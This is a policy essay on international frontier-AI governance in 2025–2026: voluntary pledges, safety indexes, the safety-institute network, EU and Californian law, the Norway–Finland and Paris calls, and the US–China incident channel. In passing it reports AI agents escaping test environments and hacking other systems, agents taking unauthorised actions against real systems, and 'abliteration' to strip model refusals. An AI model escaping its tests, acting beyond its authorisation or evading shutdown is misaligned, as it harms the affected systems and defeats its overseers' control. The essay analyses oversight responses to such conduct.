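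In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. For all three, a pause would require several leading companies, including ones in the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify, and none promised to stop first.

The 2026 index scored nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven reviewers graded them on evidence collected up to 3 June, including survey answers from five companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies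 whose models anyone can download and adapt. These are good reasons to treat the overall grades as opinions. The finding about pause pledges is firmer, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

### White House pledges and Hiroshima reports

The most careful study of whether companies kept a set of promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers an earlier American initiative. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The study divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders.

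Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI satisfied 83 percent and Apple 13 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the files a thief would need to run a stolen model. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the individual company scores it reports.) Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, at 92 percent, largely because those that don't make models for generating them passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US safety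 institute test their models.

A low score here may reflect how little a company published more than how little it did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. A high score doesn't necessarily show that the pledges changed a company's behavior. Every company satisfied the indicator on reporting what its models can do, which a company selling a model would do anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the rest. They may have taken the pledges more seriously, or they may have signed because they already worked this way, as many members of the coal alliance did. The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments, so there is no record that could show which explanation is right.

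The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023, went further by asking companies to report on their practices. It produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI and, in February 2025, a reporting framework. Participating companies answer a long questionnaire covering seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. They mostly described how they test models and govern their work, and a few described tools for marking AI-generated content.

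These reports make companies easier to compare, but each company describes its own practices. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

### The network of safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. At Seoul, governments agreed that the institutes should cooperate. In November 2024 institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched a network in San Francisco. China was not a member. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries.

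The network published three joint tests in its first year. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the language tests, which examined whether models' safeguards worked in nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, and how well evaluators could judge the answers.

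The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States did not take part, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint test after that one.

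In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the renaming as a change of focus that reflected the pace of AI development. Both the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

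The network's new name describes its work fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that the network had just completed its first guidance on good practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance advises independent testers on choosing suitable tests, making results comparable and finding the most a model can do. The members plan to address AI agents next.

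The network has survived the return of Donald Trump, and the United States is still a member even though his administration rejected the Paris declaration. It probably survived because it requires so little of its members. It cannot demand access to a model or stop a release, and its joint tests are meant to improve testing methods. Those methods would still be useful to a government with those powers, because regulators cannot enforce a risk threshold unless they can measure whether a model has crossed it.

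### Pledges that became law

The European Union and California now require the largest developers to have the kind of safety frameworks companies promised in Seoul, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same.

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code also requires measurable risk tiers, which would rule out much of the vague language in the voluntary frameworks.

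Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The companies' record on their Seoul promises was a poor guide to these choices, since Meta had published the framework it promised and Mistral had not.

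California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also publish any significant change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This provides the record of changes that was missing, but a company can still weaken its framework if it explains why.

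New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026. The Seoul commitments did not include annual independent audits of companies.

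The chronology makes it doubtful that the summits led to these laws, even though the legal duties closely resemble the Seoul pledges. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament had added rules for large general-purpose models by June 2023, months before Bletchley. Three months before the Seoul summit, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that required safety protocols. The governor vetoed it, and Wiener later wrote SB 53. Safety frameworks came from METR and Anthropic in 2023. The state laws also passed while the federal government was moving away from the position it had taken at Bletchley.

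The summits more plausibly influenced what the laws contain. By the time California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, a dozen companies had published frameworks, several of them because of the Seoul deadline. Companies could hardly argue that writing one was impossible, and lawmakers could see where the voluntary versions were weak. Diplomats still use the pledges too. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. The EU and California would probably have passed laws without the summits, but with fewer examples to work from.

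Whatever their origin, the laws also apply to developers that signed nothing in Seoul, if they are large enough and do business in those places. The American laws do not depend on who is president, though Congress could override them.

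## The AI coalitions of autumn 2026

California's law on safety frameworks had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In September Australia disclosed that one of the agents had also entered a government database. By then some people in the industry were calling for slower development. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Secretary-General named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats" days before the UN General Assembly opened. Between late September and early November, governments issued two joint calls and held the Security Council's first meeting on the safety of frontier AI, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other of AI incidents.

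### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. Its signatories make three requests, each to a different audience:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
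3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The request to companies is slightly odd, because only a government can make testing mandatory. Eight of the signatory countries belong to the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models. The other signatories could pass similar laws, but the Call does not commit them to doing so.

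The United Arab Emirates could act on this request on its own. Abu Dhabi's government backs the Technology Innovation Institute, one of the companies that missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. A framework from the institute would be better evidence of the Call's influence than several more signatures.

Sharing incident reports should be the easiest part for the signatories to carry out on their own. Each government gains from reading the others' reports, and none has much reason to deviate from a common form once it exists. But the leaders set no date and assigned no one to write the form. The governments would also know mainly about incidents that affected their own countries, since most of the companies responsible are elsewhere.

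The proposed institution is the most ambitious part of the Call, but the leaders ask UN members only to "explore" creating it. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution's only stated power would be to call a meeting. The leaders do not specify which capabilities would cross it, a question governments had also left open after Seoul.

Finland's president published the first list, which has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two names on it because its president and prime minister both signed. The Dutch government's version a day later had 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). Early counts differ because the list stayed open to other leaders.

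The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain, but also Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and Türkiye. The leaders wrote that stronger oversight must not leave some countries further behind in sharing AI's benefits. That assurance probably helped attract governments whose main concern, as in New Delhi, is getting access to the technology at all.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from both versions. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence. But France was evidently worried about the same risks, because it raised them at the Security Council two days later.

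### The Security Council meeting

France used its September presidency of the Council to convene a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on the 23rd, chaired by its foreign minister. The Center on International Cooperation describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control.

France argued that AI makes dual-use cyber, biological and chemical expertise more accessible, which would bring AI within the UN Security Council's responsibilities. The Council can impose legal duties on every UN member, as it did with export controls in 2004. If its members accepted France's argument, they could make a coalition's voluntary standard binding on states outside the coalition.

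That is unlikely to happen soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center. This position has required little of China so far, since American opposition makes it unlikely that the Council will vote on anything demanding.

The United States, China and Russia can each veto a UN Security Council resolution, but a coalition does not need all of them to vote for it. In 1978 the plan for Namibia's independence passed even though the Soviet Union abstained and China did not take part in the vote. A coalition on frontier AI would likewise need the United States to let a resolution pass without vetoing it, and Washington objects to the direction of the talks as well as to particular terms.

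### Who signed the Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video, and some signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Canadian Prime Minister's list includes Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil-society and research bodies. The Government of the Netherlands published a list on 10 November that adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, leaving nine companies. The best count is therefore nine states and nine or ten companies, although many press reports give six states.

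The signatories named on both lists are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia and Hugging Face, which was the victim of the July attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reported.

The two calls have few supporters in common. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both the first September list and the Dutch list of November. Germany, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission signed in September but are not on the November list.

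### What the Paris Call promises

The Paris signatories made some promises jointly, while other promises apply only to governments or only to developers. No clause sets a deadline, a risk threshold or a penalty, or names a body to check compliance.

| Promise | Who makes it | Key wording | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a common framework for evaluation and risk management | Everyone | "Committed to establishing" | Nobody |
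| Publish non-sensitive test results and create a public repository | Everyone | "Agree to publish" | Nobody, but the public can see the result |
| Comply with national safety standards | Everyone | "Commit to ensure strict compliance" | National authorities and outside evaluators, unnamed |
| Clarify legal responsibility for large-scale damage | States | "Recognize the need" | Nobody |
| Disclose capabilities and known risks, and support outside evaluation | Companies | "Commit", but "where appropriate" for evaluation | Independent evaluators, unnamed |
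| Build shutdown mechanisms | Companies | "Commit to implement" | Nobody |
| Address the removal of safeguards | Companies | "Acknowledge" | Nobody |
| Improve internal governance | Companies | "Committed to working on" | Independent oversight, unnamed |
| Share information on serious incidents | Everyone | "Recognize the value" | Nobody |
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | States | "Commit to offer" | Nobody |

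The common framework is meant to cover loss of control and misuse, especially in hacking and weapons of mass destruction. The signatories mention the international network of AI institutes, but only for the role it "can play" in making tests comparable. The public repository is easier to judge, since in a year anyone will be able to check whether it exists and what it contains. But the text does not specify who decides which results are too sensitive to publish, and the results that matter most for biological weapons or hacking are likely to be withheld on those grounds.

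How much the clause on national standards requires depends on the country, although it sounds like the strictest clause. It adds little in the EU, which already has binding rules. Where a government has neither set nor recognised a standard, a company has nothing to comply with.

The companies' most substantial promise is to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". That phrase matters because the agents in the July incident came out of a testing environment, not a finished product. But the text doesn't specify when a company must use its shutdown mechanism, so a company can keep the promise just by having one. Outsiders also can't tell whether the mechanism would work on a model that was evading its operators.

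The words "within their control" exclude copies that other people have downloaded. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish models for download. For these models, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards, for example through *abliteration*, which alters a model's files so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

Developers promise to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets a company continue its current practice, even if it admits no outside testers. Seven weeks earlier, five of the same governments had called for mandatory testing by evaluators with sufficient access. The softer wording was probably needed to get companies to sign.

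The request for incident reporting also became weaker. In September the leaders asked for shared reports of serious incidents. In Paris the signatories called rapid alert systems "essential", but committed mainly to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

Governments promised even less themselves. They recognised a need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but did not promise to pass any. Their one firm promise is to let whistleblowers raise concerns about systemic risks through secure channels without fear of retaliation. EU members must already provide channels for reporting many kinds of breach, so the promise requires the most change from signatories outside the EU.

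### Does it lack teeth?

CeSIA is right that the text of the Paris Call is weak, because it sets no shared limit on risk. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the Paris signatories also set no deadline, although one would have been easy to set and had worked before. Five of the ten companies that signed in Paris had also signed in Seoul, including Mistral AI, which missed the Seoul deadline.

Macron wrote after the meeting that everyone had made commitments and that each participant's engagement would guarantee safety. His statement seems inconsistent with a text that the American government and two of the largest developers did not sign, and it doesn't address the complaint about limits.

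A better defence is that the Paris Call does not need penalties of its own, because some of its signatories already face them under domestic law. If OpenAI wrote its Paris promise on shutdown mechanisms into the safety framework that California requires, breaking it could lead to a fine, which would give the promise some legal force without another round of diplomacy. Regulators and campaigners could press companies to do this now, but the Paris Call does not require it.

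### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China dealt with each other directly. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, American officials announced plans for an incident line. The visit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis*, an Institute for Security and Technology article by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026). Within a day, though, both governments had published short texts that set up a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

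The U.S. and Chinese texts are nearly identical, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The White House refers to "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will take place "by November", while China's State Council says "in November". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

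On 10 November Bessent said the United States wanted the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to be able to alert each other directly to a serious incident, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still unclear what would trigger an alert, and neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

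Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the two leaders did discuss AI in the promised month. Accounts of what they agreed differ:

- Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
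- The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions.

Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, and such a channel can operate without publicity. But the public accounts of the summit are not evidence that the channel works yet.

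The military promise would be important if it held. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new promise would extend that principle much further. How much further is uncertain, because Bessent described the promise in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would seem to restrict weapons that choose their own targets. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which might not affect such weapons at all.

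An incident channel suits the American and Chinese governments better than a limit on their models would, and a narrow arrangement is more likely than a broad one to survive their rivalry. Neither government wants to mistake the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack, and warning each other does not slow either side's research. In September, Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His administration tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which still went ahead.

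Even a simple channel can fail in a crisis. A government that sends a warning admits that one of its companies has lost control of a model, and may reveal a weakness that the other side could use. It will therefore be tempted to wait. The receiving government may also not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The episode supports Kelly and colleagues' argument that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular meetings of the dialogue could therefore matter more than the channel.

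The arrangement also leaves out every other country. If an American company's agent entered another Australian database, the published texts would not require the US government to tell the Australian government.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain hopes to bring the holdouts and the coalitions together. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The proposed agreement is called the Manchester Compact. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain said again after the Paris meeting that it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

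The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, none of which is on the published lists for the two calls. It also works by consensus, so any of them can weaken the text. In Shenzhen, Trump said "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI [superintelligence]". A compact that his government and China's could both accept would probably look more like the New Delhi declaration than the Seoul commitments. Britain could invite willing members to sign something stricter, but it would then lose the main advantage of using the G20.

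The timetable is tight. The United States hosts the G20 leaders in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and South Korea in 2028. A one-year host has a strong incentive to finish with an announcement and leave the follow-up to its successor, which is how the AI summits lost continuity. South Korea is a fairly good successor for Britain, since it co-hosted the summit that produced the most checkable company pledges so far.

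Companies have also signed their own text, the Dumfries House Principles. As with the Seoul commitments, the value of these principles will depend on whether outsiders can tell when a company departs from them.

### How the two calls measure up

The September Call required almost no sacrifice from the governments that signed it, because most of the burden would fall on companies in the United States and China. The Paris Call could require more of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Building reliable shutdown mechanisms for models in training takes engineering work, and published test results can embarrass a company or help its competitors. But these developers may have planned to do much of this anyway, and the text's qualifications let them avoid the rest. A promise about frontier models requires little of Synthesia, which makes software for generating videos.

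Neither text has yet been through much political change. France elects a new president in April 2027, and Macron cannot run for a third consecutive term, so the Paris Call will lose its host about six months after the signing. Finland has a parliamentary election the same month, but the term of its president, who also signed the September Call, runs until 2030. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025 but signed the Paris Call under a new prime minister.

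The signatories of the September Call mainly made requests, so a government that signed it could ignore the subject from now on without breaking a specific promise. Under the Paris Call, anyone could see if the signatories never created the repository or if a government offered no channel for whistleblowers. A missing or useless shutdown mechanism would be much harder to detect and much more dangerous.

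Outsiders are showing some early signs of movement. France, Britain and Japan stayed out of the September Call but signed in November, and Bessent's presence in Paris suggests that the United States wanted at least to follow the discussion. These changes are in what governments sign or attend, though, not yet in what developers do. Stronger evidence would be Google or Meta publishing its test results in the common format, once the signatories have agreed on it.

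## What a coalition can do when the United States or China stays out

How much a coalition without the United States or China can reduce the risk from frontier AI depends partly on how developers outside it react. The following example and its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose the world has five frontier developers, each with a 4 percent chance per year of causing a serious incident, and that good safeguards cut that chance to 1 percent. With no safeguards, the chance that all five avoid an incident in a year is 0.96⁵, or 81.5 percent, so the chance of at least one incident is 18.5 percent. The table gives the same calculation for a coalition that gets three or all five developers to adopt the safeguards.

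| Invented case | Chance of at least one serious incident per year |
|---|---|
| No developer has safeguards | 18.5% |
| Three have safeguards, two outsiders stay at 4% | 10.6% |
| Three have safeguards, two outsiders speed up and reach 6% | 14.3% |
| Three have safeguards, two outsiders copy some of them and fall to 2.5% | 7.8% |
| All five have safeguards | 4.9% |

A coalition that covers three of the five developers achieves more than half of what covering all five would, as long as the other two carry on as before. If those two see a chance to get ahead and take more risks, the coalition loses nearly half of that benefit. If the risk from each of them rose to about 8.3 percent, the coalition would have no net benefit.

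The example assumes that all five developers are equally dangerous and that their incidents are independent, but a flaw in software they all use could cause several incidents in the same year. The example also counts every incident as equally bad, although an outsider that speeds up may end up with the most capable model and cause the worst incident.

The most generous assumption is that the coalition can cover three developers at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies sell and use AI. It includes the whole EU because it estimates that France's Mistral has not trained a model with enough computing power to count as frontier, and it gives the same estimate for Canada's Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic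 and Microsoft signed the Paris Call by choice, but a coalition that wants to require safeguards has to use something foreign companies need as leverage.

### Access to markets

The EU has the strongest legal powers of this kind. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, whether or not its government has joined a coalition.

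The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU can regulate the models a company sells but has little power over testing, the stage at which the July incident happened.

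People also disagree about whether European rules change how a company behaves elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues describe both sides. When the EU tightened its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. One side argues that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for Europe. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be too expensive.

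Each side is probably right, but about different safeguards. A company can't secure a model's weights in Europe alone, and it would rarely train a model twice to satisfy one regulator, but it can easily send a risk report only to Brussels. A coalition that wants its market to influence developers worldwide should therefore concentrate on training, security and testing.

Restricting a leading model would immediately hurt European businesses. Europe depends heavily on American companies for advanced AI chips, cloud computing and large models, as ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes. The United States could also retaliate, and the risk of retaliation is the main weakness of Nordhaus's tariff too. Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI regulation, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, according to Schwab and colleagues. Fines are a more credible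 threat than a ban because they do not cut off European users.

Governments outside the EU can start by agreeing to buy AI only from developers that publish a safety framework and allow independent testing. This would narrow their choice and perhaps raise prices, but it often needs no new legislation. Like the stigma on landmines, it would have little effect on outsiders who do not need the coalition's cooperation, such as a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models and sells little to foreign governments.

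### Chips, sites and electricity

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Germany supplies precision parts, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan carry out other critical stages of production. The governments of these five countries could license exports on the condition that chipmakers supply only AI developers that meet a safety standard, much as nuclear suppliers require safeguards when they export reactors.

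The allies' leverage also includes talent and energy, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). If the United States excluded them from a national AI project, the paper suggests, they could start their own by combining Dutch and East Asian chip production, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could pay for the start of such a project.

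The same work acknowledges two problems with this plan. Withholding these resources would slow the United States relative to China, and East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China. In the invented example, slowing one outsider could give the other a reason to speed up.

The Netherlands' leverage through ASML also has practical limits. Existing data centres would keep running, so a restriction on new chipmaking machines would take years to have its full effect. ASML's advanced machines contain American parts, which gives the US government influence over where they go. The Netherlands has also used up much of its leverage against China, because it has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines there. It could offer China access in return for safeguards, but the United States would strongly object.

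More modestly, a government could allow data centres to be built in its country only if the operator reports large training runs and admits inspectors. The condition would apply to American and Chinese companies alike, at least for the work they do there. Canada, France, the Nordic countries and the Gulf states could all offer enough electricity to make developers consider accepting it.

But a developer that dislikes the terms can build at home or in another country that offers a site. Each host is therefore tempted to offer looser terms than the others, so a coalition would need something like the nuclear suppliers' "no undercut" policy. Hosting can also be unpopular. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a proposed American-led technology hub the size of about 3,000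 football fields. A government under such pressure may find strict conditions easier to defend than generous ones.

### Incident reports and testing

Countries without frontier developers learn things that developers and their home governments may not know. Across ten evaluation runs, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. If governments shared such reports in a common format, each could look for the same behaviour in its own networks. A country that stayed out could not block this, though participants would need to commit some staff time and be willing to admit embarrassing breaches.

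A coalition could also collect information on incidents that existing laws don't require anyone to report. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the incident rules in the EU and California, which found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. Governments in the coalition could have their own agencies and testers report both on a shared form. They still wouldn't learn of near misses inside companies in California or Hangzhou unless the companies chose to disclose them.

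Britain has the most to offer on testing. The government has set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, on top of £200 million already allocated, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Only part of this is for testing, but few other governments could pay for a comparable testing institute. Developers have reason to cooperate with a good institute, because it can find flaws before criminals do and its approval may reassure customers.

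*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) goes further, arguing that a third country with this kind of expertise can mediate between the United States and China and certify what each has done when the two cannot credibly check each other's AI capabilities or promises. That would be valuable, but most testing bodies are far from able to do it. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had created almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings. A developer that dislikes a tester's conclusions can also refuse it access to the next model.

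Testing and incident reports do not make a developer safer by themselves. In the invented example, they would help a government work out which developers were at 4 percent and which were at 1 percent. The government would then need a market rule, a purchasing condition or public pressure to change the behaviour of the developers at 4 percent.

### American opposition and American coalitions

The United States opposes new institutions that could oversee its AI companies. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before G20 technology and trade ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September 2026, a White House official said the US would press other members not to create AI oversight bodies. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Stan notes that the American request is effective because it is procedural. Governments only have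 to refrain from setting up a body that could write its own rules; they do not have to accept any American ones.

The ministers reached a consensus the next day. Their statement covers six subjects, including workforce training, intellectual property and supply chains, but not safety, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The ministers also adopted the Carolina Principles, which favour existing rules for each industry over new requirements, MeriTalk reported.

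The principles do leave some room for regulation. *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* quotes their aim of focusing new rules on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. An AI agent that escapes its tests and hacks another company seems a good example. Germany, Canada, Australia and Türkiye, all G20 members, still signed the September Call less than three weeks after the consensus and asked the UN to explore a new institution.

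The US government is much more enthusiastic about coalitions that secure its supplies. Pax Silica, which it leads, aims to protect the semiconductors, minerals and energy that AI needs and to reduce dependence on China for them. On 15 November the State Department announced that ten countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration under this initiative. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK.

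The declaration covers more than chips. According to ifeng, it defines "sensitive technology" to include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing equipment, and "critical infrastructure" to include ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on policies that encourage innovation. But the signatories have not agreed on a common control list or binding export restrictions, so the declaration is still closer to a signal than a durable commitment. The declaration could become firmer quickly because the United States already has export laws that apply to chips.

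The EU joined Pax Silica in June but could not agree in time to sign in San Francisco. According to ifeng, some member states thought the definitions were too broad and could let the US government draw them into new restrictions. Others worried about their freedom to regulate AI. The two sides also argued over the term "Super Intelligence", which for some participants simply means AI, according to a footnote in the final text. American officials still expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign that week.

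At least five of the nine partners that signed Pax Silica with the United States (Australia, Japan, Singapore, the UAE and the UK) also signed the September Call or the Paris Call. These governments evidently see no contradiction in doing both. But Pax Silica makes it harder to use chips as leverage for safety, because it brings many of the countries that supply the industry into a group led by the United States, the government they would need to pressure.

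### China's position on exclusive groups

On 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity. According to ifeng, the spokesperson said countries should not divide along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) described the signatories as "an exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

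At the G20 meeting in September, China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, called for open-source AI and for the UN to be the main channel for setting standards (Yicai, *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行*, 2026). This position suits China, which has many developers that publish their models and faces American export controls. A safety coalition could respond by opening its membership to China and submitting its standards to the UN, which would make it harder for China to dismiss the group as exclusive.

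Britain hopes to deal with both the United States and China. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain's relationships and expertise could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The proposed Manchester Compact would ask governments to agree on human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. But less than two months after Burnham's offer, Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration, joining an American plan to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. China may therefore reasonably doubt Britain's neutrality.

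### Do both powers have to be there?

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the two powers an even larger role. They would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council, and having few parties would keep it flexible.

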